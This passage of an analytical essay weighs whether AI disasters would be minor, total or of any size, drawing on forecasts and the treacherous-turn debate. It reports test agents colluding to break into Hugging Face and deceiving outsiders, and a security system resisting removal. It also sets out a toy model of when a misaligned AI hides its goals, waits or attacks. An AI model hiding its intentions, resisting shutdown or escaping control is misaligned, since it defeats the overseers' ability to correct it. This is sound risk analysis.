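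The cyber abilities that AI models show on tests have not yet led to mass harm, however. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* records one of the sceptics' better points, which is that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, even though it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. There have been smaller attacks. The Jakarta Post lists recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services offline for days.

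The variety of targets limits the size of an attack. Power companies and waterworks use different equipment, some of which can be run by hand, and attackers have to break into each company separately unless the companies share a supplier. Even the scenario with three months of blackouts on two continents would cost $2.3 trillion, well under Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion threshold. To kill 10 million people, an attack would probably have to last long enough to interrupt food and water as well. The attackers usually remain at large, though, and may have left hidden ways back in, so operators can't fully trust the systems they restore.

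### Military escalation

Suppose a military AI system mistakes an exercise for an attack and responds. The other side's automated defences react within seconds, and each response looks like confirmation of hostile intent. By the time commanders understand what happened, people have died and both governments are under pressure to retaliate. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, calls this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, when financial markets fell suddenly.

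In one of the 12 scenarios in the Apollo review, an AI system misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, which leads to an arms race and frequent skirmishes. The $5.5 trillion estimate covers disrupted trade but not the direct costs of fighting, so it is probably too low.

The size of the disaster depends mostly on which weapons the systems control. A nuclear war could be existential, while drone skirmishes might kill very few people. RAND Corporation researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How AI could put humanity at risk*. They added that this could change if governments brought AI into the decision chain or a system gained unauthorised access. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that nuclear facilities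 are cut off from the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive.

Khlaaf's point is a good answer to the idea that an AI system could hack its way to a launch, but a weaker answer to escalation, because an automated clash could convince human leaders that they are under attack and lead them to order a launch themselves. According to the Center for AI Safety, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships in 1962, and the commander Vasily Arkhipov refused. Faster automated exchanges would leave less time for a refusal like his.

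If an AI started a war between states, switching it off would not end the war. The states could keep fighting for years, but their leaders could also negotiate a ceasefire.

### Many systems failing at once

If thousands of organisations depend on the same AI model, a faulty update or an unusual situation could make every copy go wrong in the same way on the same day, even without an attacker. Hospitals, banks and shipping firms, which would normally help one another through an outage, would all be in trouble at once. Backup systems that used the same model would fail too, and staff who had not done the work by hand for years might not remember how.

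Stix and colleagues argue that this danger would remain even if researchers solved misalignment, since software can malfunction whatever its goals are. The $16.7 trillion scenario involves a related dependence. AI-run companies become a large part of the economy, and people eventually decide to shut them down. The shutdown succeeds but causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

The harm depends on how many organisations share the faulty system, how long a replacement takes, and whether people can manage without the system in the meantime. The Center for AI Safety recommends loose coupling, which means keeping the parts of a system separate enough that a failure in one doesn't spread. Using a mix of models would help for the same reason. A pure malfunction involves no opponent, so engineers can start repairs as soon as they find the fault.

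In the $13.3 trillion scenario, companies across many sectors install a security system that comes to treat human administrators as a security risk. It locks them out and then resists removal from firmware and backups. This is partly a malfunction, since the system has no hostility towards people, but engineers trying to get a port working again still have to overcome its resistance.

### A misaligned AI acting by itself

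To act freely, a misaligned system would first need to escape the computers its developers control. It could then copy itself elsewhere, steal or earn money, and get people to do what it couldn't by paying or deceiving them. It might cause serious harm because people were in the way of a goal, such as getting more computing power. By then it could be running in many places, so shutting down one copy would achieve little.

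The first of these steps is no longer speculative. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test was scored.

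How the attack happened matters more here than the damage it did. The agents had no apparent wish to harm anyone, and an ordinary incentive to do well on a test was enough to lead them to break into a real company's computers. OpenAI also did not catch them during the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

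RANE's *Cyber AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026) reports another case, which came to light on 4 August. During a cybersecurity test run by AISI, agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions and tried to deceive real people in outside organisations.

Neither incident has any reported deaths, so both fall short of OpenAI's 50-death threshold and very far short of the millions of deaths that would make a global catastrophe. If the breach of Hugging Face did less than $1.4 billion of damage, Stix and colleagues would probably class it as a deviation. Some warnings of future harm are also modest by these standards. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September that within months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet and cause billions of dollars of damage, according to the Los Angeles Times. A loss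 of $5 billion would be 1/2,000 of $10 trillion. Some experts called Amodei's scenario far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented.

For now, a misaligned system is limited by its dependence on people. They provide its electricity, chips and repairs, and it needs them for most physical work, so much of its power would depend on money and persuasion. These limits would weaken if robots could build and maintain factories without people. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN that he regards this as a point of no return, but Elon Musk's Tesla has repeatedly missed its own dates for bringing a humanoid robot to market.

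This disaster is the most likely of these to leave survivors facing an active opponent. If engineers restored the power, the AI system could cut it off again the next day, so survivors would have to contain or remove the system before they could rely on any repair.

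## Would AI disasters be either minor or total, or could they be of any size?

Some researchers doubt that a misaligned AI would cause a major disaster that humanity survives. They argue that an AI able to do enormous damage would also realize that a failed attack would get it shut down, so it would wait until it could win. There would be small failures before that point and then one that humanity does not survive, with little in between. Other researchers expect failures of every size, growing as AI systems become more capable.

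If capable AI systems do wait, survivable disasters will come almost entirely from human misuse and accidents, and there is less reason to plan for rebuilding under attack from a hostile AI.

### The case for all or nothing

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at everything) will kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots". A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident that could lead people to guard against worse ones. They think an AI able to kill every human would not make a mistake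 clumsy enough to let people shut it down at the last second.

Bostrom had described the underlying behaviour a decade earlier and named it the "treacherous turn". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines driverless trucks crashing and military drones firing at civilians. Engineers make the software smarter, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude, from good data, that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in isolation, find that it cooperates, and release it. But the system was cooperating only because it was weak, and once it is strong enough, it acts on its own goals without warning.

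"Strong enough" here means having a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. *Treacherous Turn*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why behaviour might change sharply at that point. A weak agent gets more of what it wants by trading and cooperating, and it wants to seem friendly because its operators can still shut it down or change its goals. An agent that can take what it wants by force and resist its operators no longer has either reason to behave well.

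The argument has several premises, and someone could accept some of them and reject others:

1. The AI has goals that conflict with ours, and it would achieve them far better if it controlled the world.
2. A failed attack would expose those goals, and people would then shut the AI down or retrain it.
3. The AI understands this and can judge fairly well whether an attack would succeed.
4. It can hide its goals for as long as necessary.
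5. Its chances improve if it waits, and its developers are unlikely to replace it in the meantime.
6. AI systems that are too weak to win are also too weak to do much damage.
7. When an AI with a decisive strategic advantage attacks, humanity never recovers.

Yudkowsky and Soares support something close to the sixth premise with an analogy. They say an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. This is a good reason to doubt that harm rises in proportion to ability, but it doesn't give us good reason to expect the harm to stay small, because a system that could never defeat humanity might still be able to help someone make a virus.

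Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could cause disasters that people survive. One of their examples is a terrorist who uses AI to create a bioweapon that "decimates the population". Taken literally, that would meet the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. But they think such disasters would almost always involve an AI much less intelligent than the one they fear most.

They also make a separate claim, often confused with this one, that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence. A passage from the book's website, which a commenter quoted in an online debate about the book, compares this to making a colleague named Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of a small town, but Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour there reveals little about what he would do with an army. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone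 Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts superintelligence with early aviation, in which test pilots risked their own lives and their colleagues could carry on after a crash, whereas a failed test of a superintelligence could kill the colleagues too.

A dozen survivable disasters could happen before that test, and there could still be only one chance to pass it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, agrees that alignment has to work on the first "critical" try, but he thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then.

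### The case for a continuum

Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, objects in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the world is too "binary". He points out that AI skills develop unevenly. A system might match the best human hackers years before it matches the best biologists, so there may be no particular day on which AI becomes able to take over. People also use AI, which strengthens their defences as the danger grows.

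Barak expects many generations of AI systems, from several companies, to work in the real world before any of them could defeat humanity. They would progress from the work of an intern to that of a manager, and perhaps eventually to running a town. For people to see no serious misbehaviour along the way, every misaligned system would have to hide its intentions, even though it still makes mistakes at its other tasks. Barak considers this possible but highly unlikely.

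Barak thinks that if alignment fails, it will fail many times, with harms that grow roughly exponentially, and that people may explain the failures away and end up in a very bad situation. He also grants that if all the AI models running our infrastructure turned malicious at once, they could do extinction-level damage. He disputes that the largest disaster would be the first one anyone noticed.

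An older argument for a continuum concerns the speed of AI progress. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version, because it is easier to build. That version would already transform the economy and provide almost as much military capability as the more powerful one.

Christiano made this measurable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the prediction in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so the world would have become very strange some time before the most dangerous systems arrived. But according to Alexander, Christiano still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which AI rapidly leaves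 everything else behind.

If progress is gradual, the most capable AI will probably have rivals that are nearly as capable, and some of them might help people fight it. It could then do terrible damage and still lose, an outcome that would be unlikely if the all-or-nothing argument were right. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, Clara Collier (2025) reports that most AI safety researchers are much less convinced than MIRI that one AI will rapidly become able to defeat everyone else combined. She adds that even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, predicts several competing AIs and plenty of chances to catch them misbehaving.

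### How gradual progress could end in a sudden attack

Collier thinks the book's argument fails without a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky denied this in response to an earlier version of her review, and I think he has the stronger case on this narrow point.

 An AI's abilities can rise smoothly while its behaviour changes all at once.

A commenter under Barak's post gave an example in which an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will attack once the estimate reaches 23%. Its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days, and on day 23 it attacks. If the developers trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, it attacks on day 18, when its real chance is 18%, and it will probably fail. Progress is equally gradual in both cases, but the timing of the attack depends on what the AI believes and how much risk it will accept.

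Another commenter, a member of the *AI 2027* team, is less hopeful than Collier's summary suggests. The commenter expects progress to be continuous but too fast for any AI to take over its company's data centre, or win the trust of the company's leaders, and then get caught before another AI succeeds.

The speed of progress still matters because it affects how long an AI has to wait. A system that could win next month has good reason to be patient, but one that would have to wait ten years might expect that its developers would replace it long before then, or that a stronger rival with different goals would win first.

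### A small model of when to attack

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A misaligned AI can try to take over now, with probability p of success, or wait until its probability of success has risen to P. The probability that its developers won't replace it before then is s. In the model, success is worth 1 to the AI, and failing or being replaced is worth 0.

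Attacking now is then worth p. Waiting is worth sP, because the AI has to remain in place and then win. It attacks now if

$$p > sP$$

Let p be 0.1 and P be 0.9. If s is 0.05, waiting is worth 0.045, which is less than 0.1, so the AI attacks now. If s is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.45 and the AI waits. The AI's choice changes when s is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

| Outcome | s = 0.05, so the AI attacks now | s = 0.5, so the AI waits |
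|---|---|---|
| It takes control | 10% | 45% |
| It attacks and fails | 90% | 5% |
| Its developers replace it before it attacks | 0% | 50% |

An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon makes a desperate attack that fails nine times in ten. Many of these failures could be survivable disasters. An AI that expects to last attacks only when it is likely to win, so its attacks succeed nine times in ten.

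A failed attack might do little harm if security staff stop it within an hour, or it might be a catastrophe if the AI releases a pathogen before it loses. The model gives the probability of failure but not the amount of damage. Even the patient AI fails in one attack out of ten, and by the time it attacks, it would be powerful enough that a failed attempt could be extremely destructive.

### Which assumptions matter most

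The length of the wait has a large effect on s. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an IAI article, describes an AI that spends decades gathering resources and trust until people depend on it for infrastructure, security and major decisions. But if its developers had a 10% chance of replacing it each year, its chance of lasting 21 years would be 0.9²¹, or about 0.11, which is just low enough for the AI in the example to attack immediately. A plan that takes decades makes sense only for an AI that is very hard to replace, or one that doesn't mind being replaced.

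Bostrom considered an AI of the latter kind. He thinks it could be indifferent to its own demise if it expected its developers to give its successor similar goals. It might even malfunction deliberately, in a way that gave the developers false confidence in the successor.

This possibility can reverse the result. Let q be the probability that a successor would achieve the AI's goals if its developers replaced it. Waiting is now worth

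$$sP + (1 - s)q$$

With s at 0.05, waiting becomes the better choice once q is above about 0.06, so a small chance that its successors will win is enough to make a doomed AI wait. But this assumes that a failed attack would ruin the successors' chances by putting people on guard. If a failed attack, now or later, left q unchanged, attacking now would be worth 0.1 + 0.9q and waiting would be worth 0.045 + 0.955q, so attacking now would be better unless the successors were certain to win. For a doomed AI to wait, it has to care about its successors and expect people to learn from its failure.

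Barak doubts that AI systems would cooperate across generations like this, because a model would have to care only about taking over the world and identify so closely with later models that it left the job to them. A reply to Barak supposes instead that AI systems above some level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, that they share enough of their goals to be patient, and that a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only systems too weak to hide their intentions, but would need methods that work on far more capable ones. Many generations of AI could fall between those two levels without any visible failures.

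Misjudgement has the opposite effect. The AI acts on its own estimate of p, which could be wrong. If it believes that its chance of success is 0.5 when the true figure is 0.1, it will attack even with s at 0.5, because 0.5 is more than 0.45, and it will fail nine times in ten. An AI would need unusually good judgement to avoid this error, since it could not practise taking over the world and would have to guess how governments, companies and other AI systems would respond.

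The number of systems matters too. Suppose 100 misaligned systems each have a 1% chance of attacking too early. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Barak similarly argues that when companies run many copies of similar systems, people would probably catch some of them. But copies of one model are likely to make the same decision for the same reasons, so 100 copies would offer far fewer than 100 independent chances of a warning.

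Finally, the model assumes that the AI wants control of the world and places no value on anything less. An AI that wanted more computing power, or a better score on a test, could benefit from a much smaller crime. It would compare that benefit with the risk of getting caught and might never consider a takeover.

Even an AI that wanted control might benefit from a partial attack if nobody traced the attack back to it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts an example from the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's own book, in which the AI secretly releases a disease that people then need its help to cure. The disaster makes people more dependent on the AI without exposing it. If investigators discovered the truth before the AI had gained control, people would have survived a very large disaster caused by the kind of strategic system that supposedly doesn't cause survivable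 ones.

### Would victory be final?

The last premise is that nobody could recover from an attack by an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. This is nearly true by definition, since such an AI can overcome all opposition. The main disagreement is about whether any AI will gain such an advantage, and how it could know that it had.

Soares expects a superintelligence to gain great power from very little. He told CNN, in the report carried by Scripps News, that he worries about an AI that could start with almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, not about one taking ours. Xing, the Carnegie Mellon professor who doubted that AI could easily build a pathogen, called this sort of appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving". He wants a chain of physical evidence before governments base laws on such claims.

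Xing's demand is reasonable for any particular weapon or plan, but it doesn't refute the general claim, because people often fail to predict how a much stronger opponent will beat them. But this means that confidence in a decisive strategic advantage comes mostly from an argument about intelligence, with little direct evidence. If intelligence helps less with factories, supply chains and armies than Soares expects, even a very clever AI could start a war and lose it.

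### The agents that did not wait

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted before they were strong enough to avoid the consequences. So did the agents that tried to deceive outsiders during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. These incidents are evidence that misaligned behaviour won't all stay hidden until the end, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that it will. Their 2025 supplement had already listed AI systems that cheated on coding problems, tried to blackmail their operators and tried to escape from servers in laboratory settings.

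The agents at Hugging Face also seem to have been mainly trying to find out how a test was scored, which is a much smaller aim than control of the world. The timing model doesn't apply to a system with that aim. Their behaviour fits two views equally well: Barak's prediction of repeated failures, and the view that weak systems make clumsy mistakes but strong ones will not.

A more informative incident would be one in which an AI tried to gain control over its developers, made real progress and then got caught. Several such incidents, each more serious than the last, would be strong evidence that AI disasters could be of any size.

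A lack of incidents would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that alignment was working or that AI systems had learned to wait before misbehaving. In a comment on Barak's post, one of his co-authors on a paper about scheming (an AI secretly pursuing its own goals) warned that observed misbehaviour may fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests. Companies also have commercial reasons to train away visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause. The result would look like progress, like the falling accident rate in Bostrom's story.

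### Misuse and accidents

The reasoning about patience doesn't apply to accidents, because a faulty system doesn't choose when to fail. It applies only weakly to people who misuse AI. A criminal gang wants a ransom and a terrorist group may want to kill as many people as it can, but neither needs to be able to conquer the world for an attack to be worthwhile.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) endorses the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, but it also treats pandemics and attacks on critical infrastructure, both made possible by weaker AI, as serious possibilities. Its examples of past cyberattacks vary a good deal in size. In 2015, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which led to regional fuel shortages and a $4.4 million ransom payment.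 More recently, attackers used AI coding agents to breach nine Mexican government agencies. Better tools could make such attacks larger without making them total disasters.

Even if AI disasters could be of any size, some sizes may be much more likely than others. If each person with a new disease infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person will infect about ten people before it dies out. If each infects 1.1 others, then in the simplest textbook model the disease eventually infects about 18% of the population, unless people take precautions. A slight difference in the pathogen can therefore separate a local outbreak from a global disaster, though even the global disaster in this example leaves most people uninfected.

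Sienicki and Sienicki argue that misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition each need a separate causal explanation, and that evidence for one step of a pathway doesn't establish the other steps. The same caution applies to the size of disasters. A gap in size between minor and total disasters is most plausible for a strategic AI that wants control, judges its chances well and can afford to wait. It is less plausible for a misaligned AI with smaller aims or poor judgement, and least plausible for misuse and accidents. Someone who accepts everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about superintelligence could reasonably expect a weaker AI to help cause a pandemic that kills 100 million people.

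## What share of AI catastrophes do forecasters expect to be permanent?

In the largest forecasting tournament on the subject, both superforecasters and AI experts thought an AI catastrophe would probably not cause extinction. The superforecasters' figures imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the experts' figures imply 25%. Other surveys and reviews give shares from under 1% to over 90%, partly because they ask about different events.

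### Getting the share from two forecasts

Surveys rarely ask how likely an AI catastrophe would be to become permanent. Several ask for the probability of extinction and, separately, for the probability of a lesser disaster. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimate:

$$r = \frac{P(\text{extinction})}{P(\text{catastrophe})}$$

If every extinction also counts as a catastrophe, r is the probability that a catastrophe ends in extinction. Someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 2% chance of extinction has an r of 20%. The other 8 percentage points are the chance of a catastrophe with survivors.

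Those 8 points can still include unrecoverable collapses and dystopias, so r is a low estimate of the share of catastrophes that are existential. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, r is at most 1 − Q and may be a good deal lower.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks. They made individual forecasts, then debated them in teams and revised them. Forecasts for 2100 couldn't be scored in time to award prizes, so for long-range questions the institute rewarded participants who correctly predicted one another's forecasts. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

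*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

A catastrophe, in the tournament, kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 830 million people today. Extinction means a population below 5,000. The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the nuclear figures from a companion post by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the figures on pathogens from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

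| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 1.75% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 0.79% |
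| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% | 2% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Natural pathogens | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% | 0.84% |

Superforecasters gave extinction a probability of nearly one in five after an AI catastrophe, but thought it very unlikely after a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, even if a tenth of humanity had died. Scott Alexander, writing about the tournament on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023, suggested that this may be because an AI can deliberately hunt down survivors.

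Participants also gave reasons to expect survivors. Hadshar reports that one team pointed to the two million people living in the Sahara. Another thought an AI would have no more reason to kill people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. These arguments are good if the AI kills people only because they threaten it, but they fail if it uses up something everyone needs, a possibility some participants also raised.

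The biorisk experts' 33% is higher than the AI experts' 25%, but only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. Williams also suggests that biorisk experts may have been thinking of an AI that deliberately releases a pathogen, in which case the table's rows overlap.

Superforecasters think AI is about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but less than half as likely to cause a catastrophe with survivors. Someone who cares mainly about survivable catastrophes could therefore use these forecasts to argue for putting nuclear war first. The experts' forecasts don't support that argument, since the experts consider AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause either outcome.

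The ratio for AI also rises with the time horizon. Superforecasters' medians imply 1% for 2030, 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100, while the experts' imply 6%, 22% and 25%. This may be because forecasters pictured weaker AI systems in the earlier years, which could help cause a pandemic but couldn't kill the survivors.

### A ratio of medians is not a median ratio

The 18% and 25% may not describe what a typical forecaster believes. A median is the middle answer to one question, and the person in the middle on catastrophe may be nowhere near the middle on extinction. Take three invented forecasters:

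| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| B | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Median | 2% | 0.9% | 10% |

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 45%, but the median of the three ratios is 10%. The same problem affects the differences in the tournament table. To avoid it, an analyst would have to calculate each participant's ratio before taking the median.

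Even within the tournament, the ratio varies a lot between groups of forecasters. Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of each group that was best at predicting other people's forecasts. The ratio for AI is 4.8% among those 16 superforecasters, compared with 18% for superforecasters as a whole, and 8% among the five AI experts, compared with 25% for all the AI experts. Both subgroups gave lower estimates of catastrophe than their full groups, but their estimates of extinction were proportionally much lower still. It isn't clear that they deserve extra trust. Superforecasters did well at this mostly by predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small community whose members talk to one another a lot.

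Estimates of small probabilities are also very sensitive to wording. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that in the full report, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants. But even if the wording lowered superforecasters' extinction estimate only tenfold and left their catastrophe estimate unchanged, the ratio of extinction to catastrophe would fall from 18% to 1.8%.

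### The threshold changes the answer

A lower threshold for "catastrophe" includes more small disasters, so extinction makes up a smaller share of the total. For example, biorisk experts in the tournament gave a 10.25% chance of an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, a 3% chance of one that kills more than 10%, and a 1% chance of one that causes extinction. Extinction is therefore about a tenth of the risk at the 1% threshold and a third at the 10% threshold.

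Superforecasters gave 4%, 0.8% and 0.01% for the same three events. They agree fairly well with the experts about the first step, putting the share of smaller disasters that grow into the larger one at 20%, compared with the experts' 29%. Their estimates for the last step differ by a factor of more than 25.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an older survey, gives a much more extreme picture. It collected best guesses from people at an Oxford conference on such risks. For superintelligent AI before 2100, the median answers were a 10% chance of at least a million deaths, a 5% chance of at least a billion, and a 5% chance of extinction. Extinction therefore makes up half of the risk of at least a million deaths and all of the risk of at least a billion. Taken literally, these medians leave no room for an AI disaster that kills a billion people without causing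 extinction, which is close to the all-or-nothing view. The same people did not treat every exotic technology this way. For weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, their median answers were 10% for at least a billion deaths and 5% for extinction. But the survey was informal, and the two 5% medians for AI could be equal only because several people rounded their guesses.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus came out in between. For 2100, Hadshar quotes their figures as 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than 10% of humanity and 1.9% for one that kills more than 95%, a ratio of 48%. But the second event need not mean extinction, since up to 5% of today's population, or 415 million people, could survive and might well rebuild.

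### From a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment

Extinction is only a stand-in for permanence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) addresses permanence more directly by estimating the probability that a costly failure becomes a permanent loss of human power. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, split the argument for existential risk into six steps, all to occur by 2070, and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

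| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
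| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's first four probabilities gives a 14% chance of the trillion-dollar damage, and multiplying all six gives about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. The product of the last two, 38%, is the share of these failures that become existential, so on his numbers about three in five are survivable. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate of existential catastrophe to more than 10%.

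The superforecasters' numbers come from a project by the forecasting company Good Judgment, which Carlsmith describes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Multiplied together, their probabilities give about a 10% chance of the trillion-dollar damage, close to Carlsmith's 14%. But they give only a 2% chance that the damage leads to an existential catastrophe. So the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree mostly about whether people could stop such a failure from becoming permanent, and whether it would be a catastrophe if they couldn't.

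Carlsmith regards the last of these questions as largely a matter of ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Without that step, his share is 40% and the superforecasters' is 5%. When asked directly for the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route, the superforecasters said 1%, about five times what their answers to the separate steps imply. Dividing that 1% by their 10% for damage gives a share of about 10%, rather than 2%.

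Twelve people who reviewed Carlsmith's report also gave estimates, and nine of them gave usable numbers for both of the last two steps. Their shares run from 0.5%, for the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubted that disempowerment would be permanent, to 93%, for the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had little faith in society's response. The median of the nine shares, each calculated from one person's own answers, is 45%. Nate Soares, who isn't among the nine because he merged the two steps, thought that only a narrow range of AI ability would allow a failure that was very damaging but still correctable.

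Carlsmith's figures cover only misaligned systems that seek power. A pandemic that terrorists started with the help of AI would count as an AI catastrophe in many surveys but not in his fourth step. His $1 trillion threshold is also low enough that the three months of blackouts in the Apollo review would exceed it.

### What the sceptics expect instead

Forecasters can think extinction this century is unlikely and still be quite pessimistic about AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. After eight weeks of reading and arguing, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

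The gap was much smaller when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. The worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the worried group expected this in 2045.

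The sceptics seem to believe that serious harm from AI is fairly likely in the long run and that very little of it will be an existential catastrophe this century. Dividing 0.12% by 30% doesn't show that they think almost every AI disaster is survivable, because the two forecasts cover different periods. The 30% includes extinctions after 2100, and it could include permanent dystopias, which are existential too.

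Alexander found a similar ambiguity in the 2022 tournament. He inferred that participants must see a substantial chance that AI kills many people but not everyone, and offered three explanations. Humans might win a war against the AI. The AI might cause a disaster, for example by helping terrorists, without being able to kill everyone. Or it might defeat humanity but let people live on in some form. The first two are survivable, but the third would be existential if people never regained control. A forecast of deaths alone doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

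A more recent study covers a disaster that humanity would survive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts thought the risk would rise substantially if language models passed certain capability tests. The study's death threshold is more than 8,000 times lower than the tournament's, so it helps estimate how common smaller disasters might be, but not what share of disasters would be permanent.

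### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its participants badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Three of them concerned AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given the results that occurred probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Both groups' forecasts were further off for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

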